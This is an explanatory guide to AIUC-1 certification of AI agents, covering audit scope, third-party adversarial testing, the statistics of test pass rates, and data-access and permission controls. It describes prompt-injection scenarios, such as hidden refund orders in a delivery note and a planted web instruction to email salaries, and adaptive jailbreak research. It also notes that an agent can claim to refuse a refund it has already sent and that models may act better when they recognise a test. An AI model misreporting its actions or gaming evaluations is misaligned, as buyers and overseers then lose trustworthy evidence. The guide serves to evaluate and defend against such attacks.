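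Public announcements often leave the scope unclear. Under the arrangement the Cloud Security Alliance announced in June, a company adds the AIUC-1 mark to its own entry in the STAR Registry, so a visitor may assume that the mark applies to everything the company sells. Some certifications cover several products. UiPath, which makes automation software, announced that outside evaluators had tested its "suite of AI products" across more than 2,000 risk scenarios. It named Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot after the word "including", so there may be others. The trade site IT Brief New Zealand lists the same three, also after "included", and neither account gives the number of scenarios for each product. A buyer needs the audit report to find out which products were tested, and on how many scenarios. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a seller of customer-service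 agents, advises asking for the report because certification is typically limited to specific products.

### A new model a week after the audit

Suppose the vendor replaces only the refund agent's model one week after the audit. The agent's tasks, tools and limits are the same, so it may still be inside its operating envelope. But the change is material because the new model could respond differently to the attacks that the old one resisted. AIUC lists changes to the model, its version and its provider first among its triggers for reassessment.

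AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a whole new audit where someone can demonstrate which parts of the system the change did not affect. If the refund agent's payment software rejects any refund over $50, the cap works the same way with any model. If the cap is only an instruction in the prompt, it depends on how well the new model follows instructions, and the assessor has to test it again. The vendor should also repeat the tests for prompt injection, invented answers and unsafe tool calls. The data-retention policy and the plan for security breaches probably need only a quick check.

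Two AIUC-1 requirements deal with changes to a system. E004 requires the vendor to document which changes need formal review or approval and to name someone accountable for each. AIUC's mapping for the FSB cites this requirement as evidence of how a company approves changes in its choice of model. C002 requires internal testing before deployment, but only for "system changes requiring formal review or approval". Because the vendor decides which changes those are, an auditor should check that they include a change of model.

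Even if the vendor follows both requirements, it runs the tests before launch itself. AIUC repeats its tests quarterly, so the next outside test could be about twelve weeks away. Until then, customers would be using a model that no outside tester had tried to trick into paying a refund, at least not in this agent. The new model may well be better than the old one, and a rule that made every upgrade slow and expensive would encourage vendors to keep outdated models. A quick outside test of the affected controls before the upgrade reaches customers would mostly avoid both problems.

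The vendor may not have chosen the change, because a model provider can update or withdraw a version that many agents rely on. AIUC therefore says a buyer's evidence may cover the provider's duty to give notice of changes. Without such notice, a vendor might not know that its certificate no longer matches its product.

### Tests through one interface, customers on another

A dispute about chatbots' answers to voting questions before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows how hard it can be to establish which system a test covered. The dispute did not involve a certificate, but the same problem arises with certificates.

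The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services, including Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The researchers asked questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Across the services, 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

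McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which software companies use to build Claude into their own products. Ordinary voters are more likely to use the Claude.ai app. The non-profit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface.

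Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. The same model can behave differently in two products if only one adds instructions, searches or links to official voting information. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes election safeguards, such as directing people to accurate voting information, and reports usage figures from Claude.ai. An error rate measured without such safeguards would be a poor estimate of what Claude.ai users saw.

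But if the non-profit's reply is correct, the safeguards made little difference to the error rate, and the objection largely fails. The word "comparable" is too vague to settle the matter. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both interfaces on the same day and report each interface's model version, instructions, web search setting and error rate.

An assessment could misjudge the refund agent if the vendor gave the testers a different version from the one customers use. A version without the usual filters would look worse, and one specially configured with a lower cap and fewer tools would look better. Sigman writes that AIUC evaluates performance "in production", meaning in the live system, while Fin lists configuring the environment as part of preparing for the assessment. These accounts are compatible if the vendor configures the test environment to match the live one. The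 audit report should state which interface the testers used and how it differed from the one customers use.

### How long the certificate lasts

According to Fin, an AIUC-1 certificate is valid for twelve months, provided that technical testing takes place at least every three months. To stay certified after that, a vendor must be re-certified, which involves another audit. Fin says certification takes roughly four to ten weeks, so if a vendor leaves renewal until the last month, its certificate could lapse.

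AIUC chose this period for its own scheme, but accredited certifiers of ISO management systems have less freedom. Some had been issuing one-year certificates, partly to make sure clients paid for the next audit. European Accreditation's *Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026), guidance from the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, rejects the practice as inconsistent with the three-year cycle. A twelve-month certificate suits an agent better than a three-year one, but much can still change before it expires.

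What happens between audits therefore matters more than the expiry date. In ordinary certification, the client must often report changes. For example, *Changes that affect the certificate*, from the healthcare certifier AACI, requires certified organisations to notify AACI of changes affecting their scope. AACI then reviews the nature and impact of each change. The July 2026 text of AIUC-1 does not require the vendor to notify AIUC or the auditor of changes. The vendor's certification contract may include such a requirement, and the purchasing manager should ask to see it.

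She can also write her own triggers into the purchase contract. AIUC's list for the FSB is a good starting point. It includes changes to:

- the model, its provider or its safety settings
- prompts, data sources and filters
- tools, permissions, spending authority and approval thresholds
- memory, autonomy and delegation to other agents
- monitoring, logging and human oversight
- hosting and critical suppliers
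- the scale of use, the customers served or the purpose
- the threat environment, including a serious incident or near miss

The last two can happen without anyone changing the software. In the one-week sample that Anthropic published in mid-October, about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Comparing the system's settings before and after would not have revealed this tenfold increase within weeks. A refund agent could see a similar shift in January, when people return Christmas presents, so the vendor needs to monitor how customers use the agent as well as what its engineers change.

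AIUC suggests that an assurance record could also state whether a system is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. This status would be more useful to the manager than an expiry date, because an agent can be due for reassessment while its certificate still has eleven months to run.

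## Independent testing and what a passed test shows

Even if the certificate covers the refund agent, the purchasing manager still needs to know how the testers tested it and how it performed. Six of AIUC-1's requirements have "third-party testing" in their titles. These are among the most valuable parts of the standard for a buyer, because a vendor can write an excellent refund policy and still sell an agent that doesn't follow it.

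### The six testing requirements

The table follows the July 2026 text from AIUC. The last column gives hypothetical tests of the refund agent.

| Requirement | What testers try to bring about | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| B001, adversarial robustness | Prompt injection, jailbreaks (talking a model out of its rules), malicious tool calls | A delivery note contains hidden text ordering a full refund |
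| C010, harmful outputs | Angry, distressed, offensive, biased or deceptive replies, and high-risk advice | A caller insults the agent for ten minutes |
| C011, out-of-scope outputs | Talk on subjects outside the agent's job, such as politics or healthcare | A caller asks how to treat a rash from a new jumper |
| C012, customer-defined risk | Further high-risk outputs from the risk taxonomy | A caller presses the agent to admit legal liability for an injury |
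| D002, hallucinations | Invented statements | A caller asks about a loyalty scheme that doesn't exist |
| D004, tool calls | Unauthorised actions, access to restricted information, decisions beyond the agent's scope | A caller asks for a refund on somebody else's order |

All six requirements call for testing at least once a quarter. For every requirement except B001, the vendor must appoint qualified outside assessors and keep records of their qualifications and independence. It must also document the scope of the tests, the results and any fixes, and track how long the fixes take. C010 mentions one industry benchmark, ToxiGen, a public collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The others name none, which is reasonable because no public benchmark could cover one shop's refund policy.

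An auditor typically looks for a third-party evaluation report that covers the risks tested, the method, the findings and the deadlines for repairs, according to *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an unofficial copy of D004 on myctrl.tools. The copy does not list a pass rate among the things the report must contain. It marks D004 as mandatory and links it to agents with an "automation" capability, which the refund agent has.

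Although B001's title contains the words "third-party testing", neither its requirement to "implement adversarial testing program" nor the controls beneath it mention an outside tester. The vendor should classify the attacks it might face, test against them every quarter, store the records securely, and assign each problem to someone with a deadline. On a literal reading, the vendor's own engineers could do all of this. AIUC's mapping for the FSB is inconsistent about whether this testing is external. One entry includes B001 under "external evaluation of the deployed system", but another lists adversarial testing separately from the "external tests".

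The gap probably makes little difference for certified agents today, because AIUC runs adversarial tests itself before issuing a certificate. It matters more when a vendor says it "follows" AIUC-1 without being certified, because that vendor could claim to meet B001 even if no outsider has ever run adversarial tests on its agent.

The title of C012 can also mislead, because the "customer" in "customer-defined" risks is most likely AIUC's customer, the vendor, rather than the retailer. C012 refers to the risk taxonomy, which the vendor writes under another requirement, C001. If the retailer is worried about a particular risk, she should check that it is on the vendor's list, because otherwise nobody has a reason under C012 to test it.

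### Misuse, and the developer's own results

A vendor can meet F001 and F002, the two requirements on misuse, with the model developer's own test results if they cover both the model's dangerous capabilities and the measures that mitigate them. Neither requires an outside test of the agent, and blocking and monitoring by the vendor are optional.

There is a decent case for this arrangement. Whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent depends mainly on the model, and the model's developer has more expertise and better access to it than a company that sells refund software. It would be wasteful for every such company to repeat the developer's work.

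Still, this evidence is weaker than the evidence for tool calls in three ways. First, it is a first-party assessment, because the developer is assessing its own product. Second, the developer tested the model in its own set-up, which may have had safeguards that the vendor's product lacks. Third, the text requires results but doesn't require them to be good, so a vendor could apparently satisfy F001 with a document showing that the model is highly capable at hacking, as long as the document also covers mitigations.

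This should be of little concern to the retailer, because a refund agent with three tools would be of little use in a cyber attack. A company buying a coding agent, which can run the programs it writes, should ask whether anyone has tested the agent itself for misuse.

### A test run, from the list of risks to the retest

A test run begins with the risk taxonomy, which sorts what could go wrong into categories and gives each a severity level. The refund agent's vendor might rate a payment to the wrong person as critical and a rude reply as minor. Under C001, the vendor chooses severity grades "appropriate to organizational context and risk tolerance", so two vendors can grade the same failure differently. A finding of no critical failures therefore depends partly on how the vendor defined the term.

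The testers then turn each category into scenarios. ElevenLabs, a certified company that makes AI voice agents, reports that the scenarios are modelled on documented failures of real AI systems. They also depend on what the agent can do, according to Limebear's guide *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, which ElevenLabs publishes; a voice agent, for example, faces voice-specific risks. To test the refund agent, a tester could open a chat, give another customer's order number and claim to be that customer's husband. The testers should decide before they begin what counts as failure, which here would be any payment on that order.

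Next, AIUC runs the scenarios. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), published by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, describes the usual approach as combining automated scenarios with human testers. The testers try things a script would miss, such as manipulating the agent through a series of innocent-looking steps.

Few companies would pay people to read and grade thousands of transcripts, so testers often use a second model as a judge. After a joint exercise in which several governments tested agents, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) concluded that testers need clear criteria without overlapping categories and should stress-test the instructions they give the judge. It also concluded that testers should record more than pass or fail, so that they can tell a safety problem from a lack of capability.

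For example, if the refund agent doesn't pay the supposed husband, it may have noticed that the order belonged to someone else, or the order database may have timed out. Both runs count as passes, but in the second case the agent might well pay him once the database is working. The grader has to check the record of tool calls as well as the conversation, because an agent can tell a customer it is refusing a refund that it has already sent.

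The published material has the least detail on the next step, deciding whether the agent has passed. Limebear says the standard produces pass and fail rates for each risk category, but the July text doesn't state what rate is good enough for any category, and it contains no grading method. Its only figure for test performance is in E004, which gives a 10% change in either direction as an example of a change that needs approval.

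AIUC recommends more than this to banks. In its refund illustration for the FSB, the test report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and retest, the remaining risk, the conditions of approval and a threshold for monitoring. The bank then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This is good advice for the retailer too, who should ask which acceptance criteria applied to her agent and who chose them.

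CFO Dive reports that KPMG's agent underwent more than 900 technical tests for its certification and that, according to the firm, they revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. This suggests that the testers grade vulnerabilities by severity and that an agent can pass with minor ones. It is unclear from this result whether the tests found any minor vulnerabilities, or what would have made them major.

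Finally, the vendor fixes the problems that testers find. According to Fin, vulnerabilities were identified and mitigated during the technical evaluation, before the final report. Such fixes are a good reason to test an agent, but they mean that a clean report may describe one that failed at first and then improved.

But the retest has to include new scenarios. If the agent paid the supposed husband, the vendor might add a line to its prompt telling it never to pay a customer's spouse. The agent would then pass the original scenario but might still pay a man who claims to be her brother. The testers should also pose as her brother, her lawyer and her neighbour. The July text requires the vendor to track its repairs, but it doesn't require the retest to include anything the vendor hasn't already seen.

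It is also unclear what happens when a certified agent fails one of its quarterly tests. Mindgard found no public procedure or grace period. The manager can use her contract to require the vendor to tell her about any failed retest and how long the repair will take.

### Where the advertised numbers come from

Descriptions of AIUC-1 often mention "over 5,000" adversarial tests. ElevenLabs itself reported, when announcing an insurance policy based on the certificate, that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. The other common figure, more than 2,000 scenarios, comes from UiPath (2026) and covers at least three products, so the average per product can't be much above 700 unless the total is well over 2,000. An earlier announcement on Business Wire, from November 2025, before UiPath was certified, mentioned quarterly testing across "1,000+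 enterprise risk scenarios".

The number of tests evidently varies between certifications. The July text sets no minimum, so a buyer can't assume that her vendor's agent went through 5,000 tests just because ElevenLabs' agent did. A lower number isn't necessarily a bad sign, because an agent with two tools gives testers less to attack than one with twenty.

A larger number of tests does not mean more kinds of attack. Mindgard explains that the figure of 5,000 refers to coverage across categories of attack, not to distinct techniques. Testers can vary one idea in several ways that are each worth trying, such as putting the same malicious instruction in a customer's message, hiding it in a document that the agent retrieves, or translating it into another language.

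ElevenLabs' figure also does not apply to the agents that its customers build. The company says its platform powers more than three million voice agents, and that agents built on it start up to 75% of the way towards certification. So by the company's own account, a customer's agent needs further work before it can be certified, including its own technical testing.

The larger problem is that the announcements give the number of tests but not the number of failures. ElevenLabs writes that the tests confirmed its agents' robustness, and UiPath says that its products underwent comprehensive testing. Fin advises buyers to look for the evaluation results in the audit report, and the manager should insist on seeing them by category.

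### What a clean run would prove

Suppose the refund agent passed all 5,000 tests. How often might it still fail?

Assume that the agent has the same chance p of failing each test, and that the tests are independent and resemble the situations the agent will meet in use. The chance of 5,000 passes in a row is then (1 − p)^5000. If p were 0.1%, this chance would be less than 1%, so passing all 5,000 is strong evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If p were 0.01%, the chance would be about 61%, so passing all 5,000 couldn't rule that rate out.

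Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the failure rate p for which a run with no failures would happen only 5% of the time. For 5,000 tests, solving (1 − p)^5000 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.06%. Dividing three by the number of tests approximates this bound.

The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests don't rule out a rate of 0.06%, which would mean 600 failures in a million uses of the kind tested. Many human call centres probably give invented answers more often than that. The same rate is less reassuring for attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. At a failure rate of 0.06%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^1000, or about 45%.

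| Tests passed with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attacks, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | Over 99% |
| 900 | 0.33% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 45% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

As the last row shows, no realistic test programme comes close to proving that an agent can withstand a persistent attacker. Showing that the attacker's chance of success is 1% or less would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

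If the testers divided 5,000 tests equally among ten risk categories, each category has only 500 tests, so the first row applies and the upper bound is 0.6%, ten times the bound for all 5,000. The manager should use the bound for the category she cares about, because an agent's politeness in 4,500 conversations is little evidence of whether it would pay the wrong person in the other 500. Someone who wanted to be 95% sure of all ten bounds at once would have to raise each one to about 1%. With ElevenLabs' average of 417 tests per category, the bound for a single category would be about 0.7%, and only if its agents never failed in that category.

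Agents are unlikely to pass every test, and even a high pass rate can leave a serious risk. If an agent passes 99% of its tests and attacks succeed at the corresponding 1% rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

This matters more when a failure can do more harm. If the payment software rejects any refund over $50, 600 failures in a million uses, at one refund each, would cost the retailer at most $30,000. The test results matter most where no such limit exists, such as when the agent could read out a customer's home address to a stranger, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

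### Attackers who learn from each refusal

These calculations favor the agent because they rely on the unsafe assumptions that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

The 5,000 scenarios might consist of 50 techniques in 100 wordings each. If an agent that resists one wording of a technique always resists the others, the test provides only 50 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% rather than 0.06%. With real agents, a change of wording sometimes changes the result, so the bound lies somewhere between these two figures. The number of scenarios alone is not enough to work out where.

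A test suite is a fixed list, but an attacker can try inputs that aren't on it. If the refund agent answers that it can only discuss orders with the account holder, the attacker knows to claim to be the account holder next time. He can try a hundred variations and build on the most promising. Once something works, he can reuse it on other customers' orders or sell it. He uses earlier results to choose attempts that are likely to succeed, so the failure rate measured on the test suite is not an upper bound on his chance of success.

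In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using methods that included automated search, reinforcement learning and human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system. More than 90% of these attacks succeeded against most of the defences. The original evaluations may have been honest, but they measured how the defences coped with attacks that weren't adapted to them.

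*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a large public competition in which participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. They tried to make the agents break their operators' policies, for example by accessing data without authorization or taking illicit financial actions. Of the 1.8 million attacks submitted, more than 60,000 succeeded, a little over 3%.

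That figure understates how vulnerable the agents were. The researchers then collected some of the strongest attacks into a benchmark and ran it against 19 models. Nearly all of the agents violated most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to break. The success rate of an average attempt, which is what a pass rate on a fixed list measures, was therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

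The joint government exercise that UK AISI describes found that agents often failed without such persistence. Agents passed only about 40% of the safeguard tests in English, and their safeguards were marginally weaker in other languages. UK AISI stresses that the dataset was small and calls the findings indicative. A retailer with customers in several countries should still ask which languages its vendor's testers used.

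The competition and the joint exercise tested models from 2025 or earlier. Vendors have since moved to newer models, so the failure rates from those tests shouldn't be applied to an agent on sale today. The gap between fixed and adaptive testing is more likely to persist, because adaptive attackers can respond to whatever defence they meet. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave better than they would with real customers, which would inflate the pass rate.

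AIUC-1 allows adaptive testing but doesn't guarantee it. B001 lists red-teaming as an example of what adversarial testing may include, and D004 leaves the method to the assessor. To find out how the agent was tested, the manager can ask whether human testers attacked it, how long they spent, whether they knew what defences it had, and how many attempts they needed to get the first improper refund. If they never got one, she can ask how many attempts they made before stopping.

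## Data policies and limits on what an agent can reach

Limiting an agent's access can stop even attacks that nobody thought to include in adversarial tests. If the support agent's login can't open payroll records, no caller can get the agent to read them out. AIUC-1 sets limits of this kind in A003, B006 and D003. Many of its other data requirements concern the vendor's promises about how it will use customers' data, but those promises don't restrict anything until someone builds software to enforce them.

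### Promises, safeguards and proof

Suppose the vendor's contract promises to delete every support chat after 30 days. That promise is a policy. The program that finds and deletes old chats each night is a safeguard. The program's log for the past six months is operating evidence, and so is a search of the live database that finds no chat older than 30 days.

Any of these can fail even when another is in order. A vendor might have a sincere policy but no deletion program, or a program set to the wrong period, such as 90 days. The program might also be set correctly but have crashed unnoticed, which would show up only in the log or the search.

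A001, which covers input data, requires both a policy and a safeguard. myctrl.tools' *Establish input data policy*, an unofficial copy older than the July text, lists the evidence that auditors typically see. The evidence for the policy is the terms of service, the privacy policy or a data processing agreement. The evidence for the safeguard is a screenshot of the deletion mechanism, which may show a scheduled job, a script, storage settings or deletion logs. Only the logs show that the program deleted anything, so a buyer who cares about deletion should ask which of these the auditor saw.

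Other schemes separate the layers more clearly. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) describes a framework with 37 principles that state what a system must achieve, and controls, such as a kill switch or a sandbox, that make those principles enforceable. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, tells assessors in one of its AI requirements to examine the policy and, separately, how often the company acted on the problems it found.

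*AIUC-1 compliance depends on a control plane for AI agents*, by the software identity industry group NHIMG, treats a review of system architecture as the decisive part of compliance, ahead of policy wording. This is right for a rule about which records an agent may open, because the rule has no effect unless software checks it at each request. But it overstates the importance of architecture to AIUC-1 as a whole, since several of the data requirements call for little more than documents.

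### What each data requirement demands

In March 2026 Aguardic listed all seven requirements then in the Data and Privacy domain as mandatory. But a mandatory requirement can contain supplemental controls, which often include the stronger safeguard. The table treats each "should" as mandatory and each "may" as supplemental. The unofficial copy of A001 supports this reading, since it labels its controls "core" and "supplemental".

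| Requirement | Mandatory policy or document | Mandatory safeguard | Supplemental |
|---|---|---|---|
| A001, input data | Policy on use, training, retention and rights | Software that enforces retention and deletion | Process for requests from end users |
| A002, output data | Policy on ownership, opt-outs and deletion | None | Software that enforces opt-outs and deletion |
| A003, agent data access | None | Limits on the data the agent can reach | Verifiable agent identities, separate permissions for each agent |
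| A004, confidential information | Guidance to users on what not to enter | None | Providers that keep no data, detection of secrets in outputs |
| A005, separation of customers | Consent and disclosure when combining data | Isolation of each customer's data | Privacy-enhancing technologies |
| A006, personal data | None | Measures against leaks through outputs and logs | Links to existing leak-prevention software |
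| A007, third-party intellectual property | Record of the model provider's protections | None | Content filters, guidance to users |
| A008, credentials and secrets | None | Detection in inputs, secure storage, keeping secrets out of generated code | Warnings to users, removal from logs |
| E006, upstream vendors | Criteria and records of assessments | None | None |
| E011, processing locations | Up-to-date record of locations | None | Procedures for transfers across borders |

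No mandatory control in A001 to A008 explicitly requires a record showing that a safeguard ran, but auditors can still demand one, and good auditors will do so.

A004 has the widest gap between its aim and its mandatory control. It calls for safeguards or technical controls to stop AI systems from leaking confidential information, but the only mandatory control is guidance against entering secrets. Even if every employee follows this guidance, an agent could find an unreleased price list in the company's document store and quote it to a customer. A limit under A003 that kept the agent out of that store would prevent the leak.

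A005 is much stronger, as it should be when competing retailers use the same vendor. The vendor has to keep their data apart. If two shops share a search index and an engineer forgets to filter by shop, one shop's agent could reveal the other's orders. An auditor can test the separation by searching from one shop's account for a record planted in the other's.

Restricting access isn't enough to meet A006, because an agent has to read some personal data to be useful. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government AI testing institutes, checked agents for five categories of data leakage on 12 routine tasks, including employee onboarding. One category covered whether an agent considers its audience, such as people inside or outside the organisation. For example, an onboarding agent needs a new employee's home address to send her a laptop. If it then posts the address to the whole team,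 it has leaked data it was allowed to read.

A007 is titled "Prevent IP violations", but a vendor can satisfy its mandatory control by documenting the model provider's indemnity. An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of certain legal claims, and it does not prevent violations. This is probably tolerable for a support agent, which has few opportunities to infringe copyright, but a company buying an agent that writes advertisements should ask about the supplemental filters.

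A008 concerns passwords, access tokens and similar secrets. Its most useful example is to fetch a credential only when a tool needs it, so that the credential never enters the text the model is working on. An attacker who gets the model to repeat that text then gets no password. Removing secrets from logs is supplemental, although the requirement itself mentions logs. This is a weak point, because someone who steals a token can often act as its owner without interacting with the agent. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from such misuse.

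### A provider that keeps the prompts

Suppose the vendor states in its policy, "We do not store your messages", and its software discards each message after replying. But the software first sends every message to the company that runs the model, which keeps it for 30 days to look for abuse. The vendor could show the auditor a clear policy, a working deletion program and a clean log, and the promise would still be false for the customer, because another company is storing her messages.

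E006 ought to expose the problem. It requires a documented assessment of the model provider, covering criteria such as data handling and ownership, so the vendor's own files should contain a document that contradicts its policy. E006 doesn't require the auditor to compare the two, though a competent auditor would. E011 can also help, because its record of processing locations is meant to include outside AI providers, so it should show that messages leave the vendor's servers.

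Using a provider that keeps no data is a supplemental control under A004. The vendor can show the contract and the no-retention setting on its account, but it can't inspect the provider's servers, so proof that the setting works has to come from the provider or the provider's auditor.

New technology may eventually supply some of that proof. The Linux Foundation introduced TRACE in August 2026. Poireault's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes it as an open standard for hardware-attested evidence about agents. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026) reports that TRACE aims to help prove that agents handle sensitive data "according to policy". Such a statement could be good evidence that the approved software ran, but it would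 be poor evidence that no other machine kept a copy of the data. For now, the vendor's easiest remedy is to correct its policy and tell customers about the 30 days.

### Deleted data in the agent's memory

A shopper tells a retailer's AI support agent that she is returning a dress because she is pregnant, and the agent saves a note that she is "expecting a baby in May". A week later she asks the retailer to delete her data. The vendor deletes the chat and correctly logs the deletion, but the note remains, and in June the agent uses it to ask her how the baby is.

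Whether AIUC-1 required the vendor to delete the note depends on whether the note counts as input or output data. If it is input data, A001 requires the vendor to have software that enforces its deletion policy. But the model wrote the note, so the vendor could call it an output. A002 would then require the vendor to disclose its deletion policy, but software to enforce that policy would be supplemental. Neither requirement mentions agent memory. A process for handling deletion requests from end users is also supplemental under A001, although privacy law may require one.

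The better reading is that the note is still her data, because it records what she said. Otherwise, a vendor could escape a deletion duty by having a model paraphrase the data. AIUC also lists memory as a boundary item, so an auditor has a good reason to ask about it.

An auditor can easily test whether data is deleted on request. The auditor opens a chat as an invented customer, mentions something distinctive, such as a parrot called Wellington, and asks for the conversation to be deleted. After the deadline, the auditor searches the chat database, memory store, search indexes and logs for "Wellington". Asking the agent whether it remembers the parrot is a useful extra check, but it can't replace the search because the agent may say no while the data is still stored.

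### Which agent is asking

A003 requires the vendor to limit an agent's access to data by task, user role, agent role and context. *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to see only contact details and the recent transactions related to a support request. It also suggests asking whether the task could be done with aggregated figures that don't identify anyone. Like the refund cap, such a limit is more reliable when it is enforced in software than when it is written in the prompt. For example, a database can return only the permitted fields.

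Software can enforce limits on a particular agent only if it can tell which agent is making a request. If three agents share a login, each has the access that any of them needs, and the log won't show which one deleted a record. The supplemental controls in A003 include a unique identity for each agent that other systems can verify cryptographically, so one agent can't impersonate another. They also include support for OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which companies already use to grant access and manage logins.

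A buyer therefore can't infer from the certificate that each agent has its own verifiable identity. B008 provides a little evidence, since it has a mandatory control on authenticating whatever calls the system, including other agents. But agents that share a valid credential would all pass that check.

AIUC asks more of banks than its own standard requires of vendors. The first outcome it proposed to the FSB for agentic systems is that every agent has "a unique, attributable identity" and no more access than its task requires. One defence of the gap is that the technical guidance is unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) set out a possible NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).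 The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the work, invites comments on a rolling basis on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In October, Booth (2026) added a second post to NIST's series on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

This defence works for cryptographic identities that many companies' systems would have to recognise, but not for giving each agent its own login, which needs no new standard. In a post based on the public comments, NIST describes many of the problems as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". AIUC could make separate logins mandatory now and leave the rest supplemental.

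An agent's identity also doesn't show what it has permission to do. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents making purchases need human authorisation and limits that others can verify cryptographically. For example, a retailer needs to know both which shopping agent is on its website and that the customer agreed to spend up to $200.

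### Permissions inherited from an orchestrator

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job among other agents. Suppose a company's onboarding orchestrator can read personnel files, change payroll, send email and book desks. It hands the desk booking to a second agent, which runs under the orchestrator's login because that was easiest to build. The second agent reads a web page about the office where somebody has planted an instruction to email out the salary list. The attack can succeed because the second agent has all of the orchestrator's permissions, when it only needs permission to book desks.

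It isn't enough to say that the second agent must have no more access than the first, because here it has exactly as much. The rule should be that it gets only those of the orchestrator's permissions that its own task requires. Writing P for a set of permissions:

P(second agent) = P(orchestrator) ∩ P(booking a desk) = {book desks}

An orchestrator with a broad login could reveal salaries to a manager who asks for them but isn't allowed to see them. Limiting the agent to data that the user may also see prevents this, but the rule can be too strict. For example, a support agent may need a fraud score that the customer must not see. In that case, the software can give the agent only "approve" or "refer" instead of the score.

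An auditor should fail a desk-booking agent that can read salaries through inherited permissions. A003 in AIUC-1 has a mandatory control to limit data access, with task-relevant information as the first example, and B006 requires restrictions that keep an agent within its authorised scope. However, AIUC-1 addresses inheritance only in a supplemental control in A003, which lists "preventing silent inheritance of elevated permissions" among its examples. A vendor might therefore argue that inheritance is acceptable in a certified system, and although that argument is weak, another auditor might pass the agent. The buyer should ask for a list of every agent in the system with the login it uses.

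Separating permissions between agents may not prevent a leak if the agents can exchange data. For example, an agent that can read salaries but not send email can pass the salaries to one that can email them. The vendor therefore has to control what agents send each other as well as what each can reach.

### Limits on actions, and on the people who set them

The Secure Controls Framework's *AI Agent Limitations* (2026) requires least privilege, meaning that an agent has only the permissions its task needs, and least functionality, meaning that it can communicate only with the systems and networks its task needs. B006 similarly restricts which services an agent can reach. D003 governs how the agent uses its tools, and B007 governs the people who can change the settings.

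D003 requires the vendor to validate tool calls, and its text includes "validating parameters before execution" as an example. Software could do this by checking only that an order number has eight digits, or by checking that the order belongs to the person asking. Only the second check would stop a payment to a stranger.

D003 also requires transaction caps and rate limits, which work best together. AIUC suggests that banks track the maximum value and speed of an agent's transactions and the time it takes to detect and contain errors. Multiplying these gives a rough ceiling on the loss from a single failure:

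maximum loss = value per transaction × transactions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

If an agent's payments are capped at $50 each and 20 an hour, and it takes six hours to notice a problem, the agent can lose at most $6,000. Without the hourly limit, an agent that made one payment a second could lose $180,000 in an hour under the same $50 cap. A buyer should ask the vendor for the payment cap, the hourly limit and the time it takes to notice a problem.

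Human approval is a supplemental control. It matters more for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer's account, than for small payments that the company can recover, because a cap on value doesn't help with the former. If a vendor uses approvals, the reviewer should see the tool call itself, because an agent could ask "Pay Ms Jones $400?" when the call it has prepared would send the money to someone else's account.

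B007 is easy to overlook because it concerns human users. It requires access based on a person's job, restrictions on who can change the system's behaviour or tools, and a review of access at least every quarter. Without these controls, an engineer could raise the payment cap and forget to lower it. The quarterly reviews leave dated records, so the vendor should have operating evidence ready.

### Whether the data is any good

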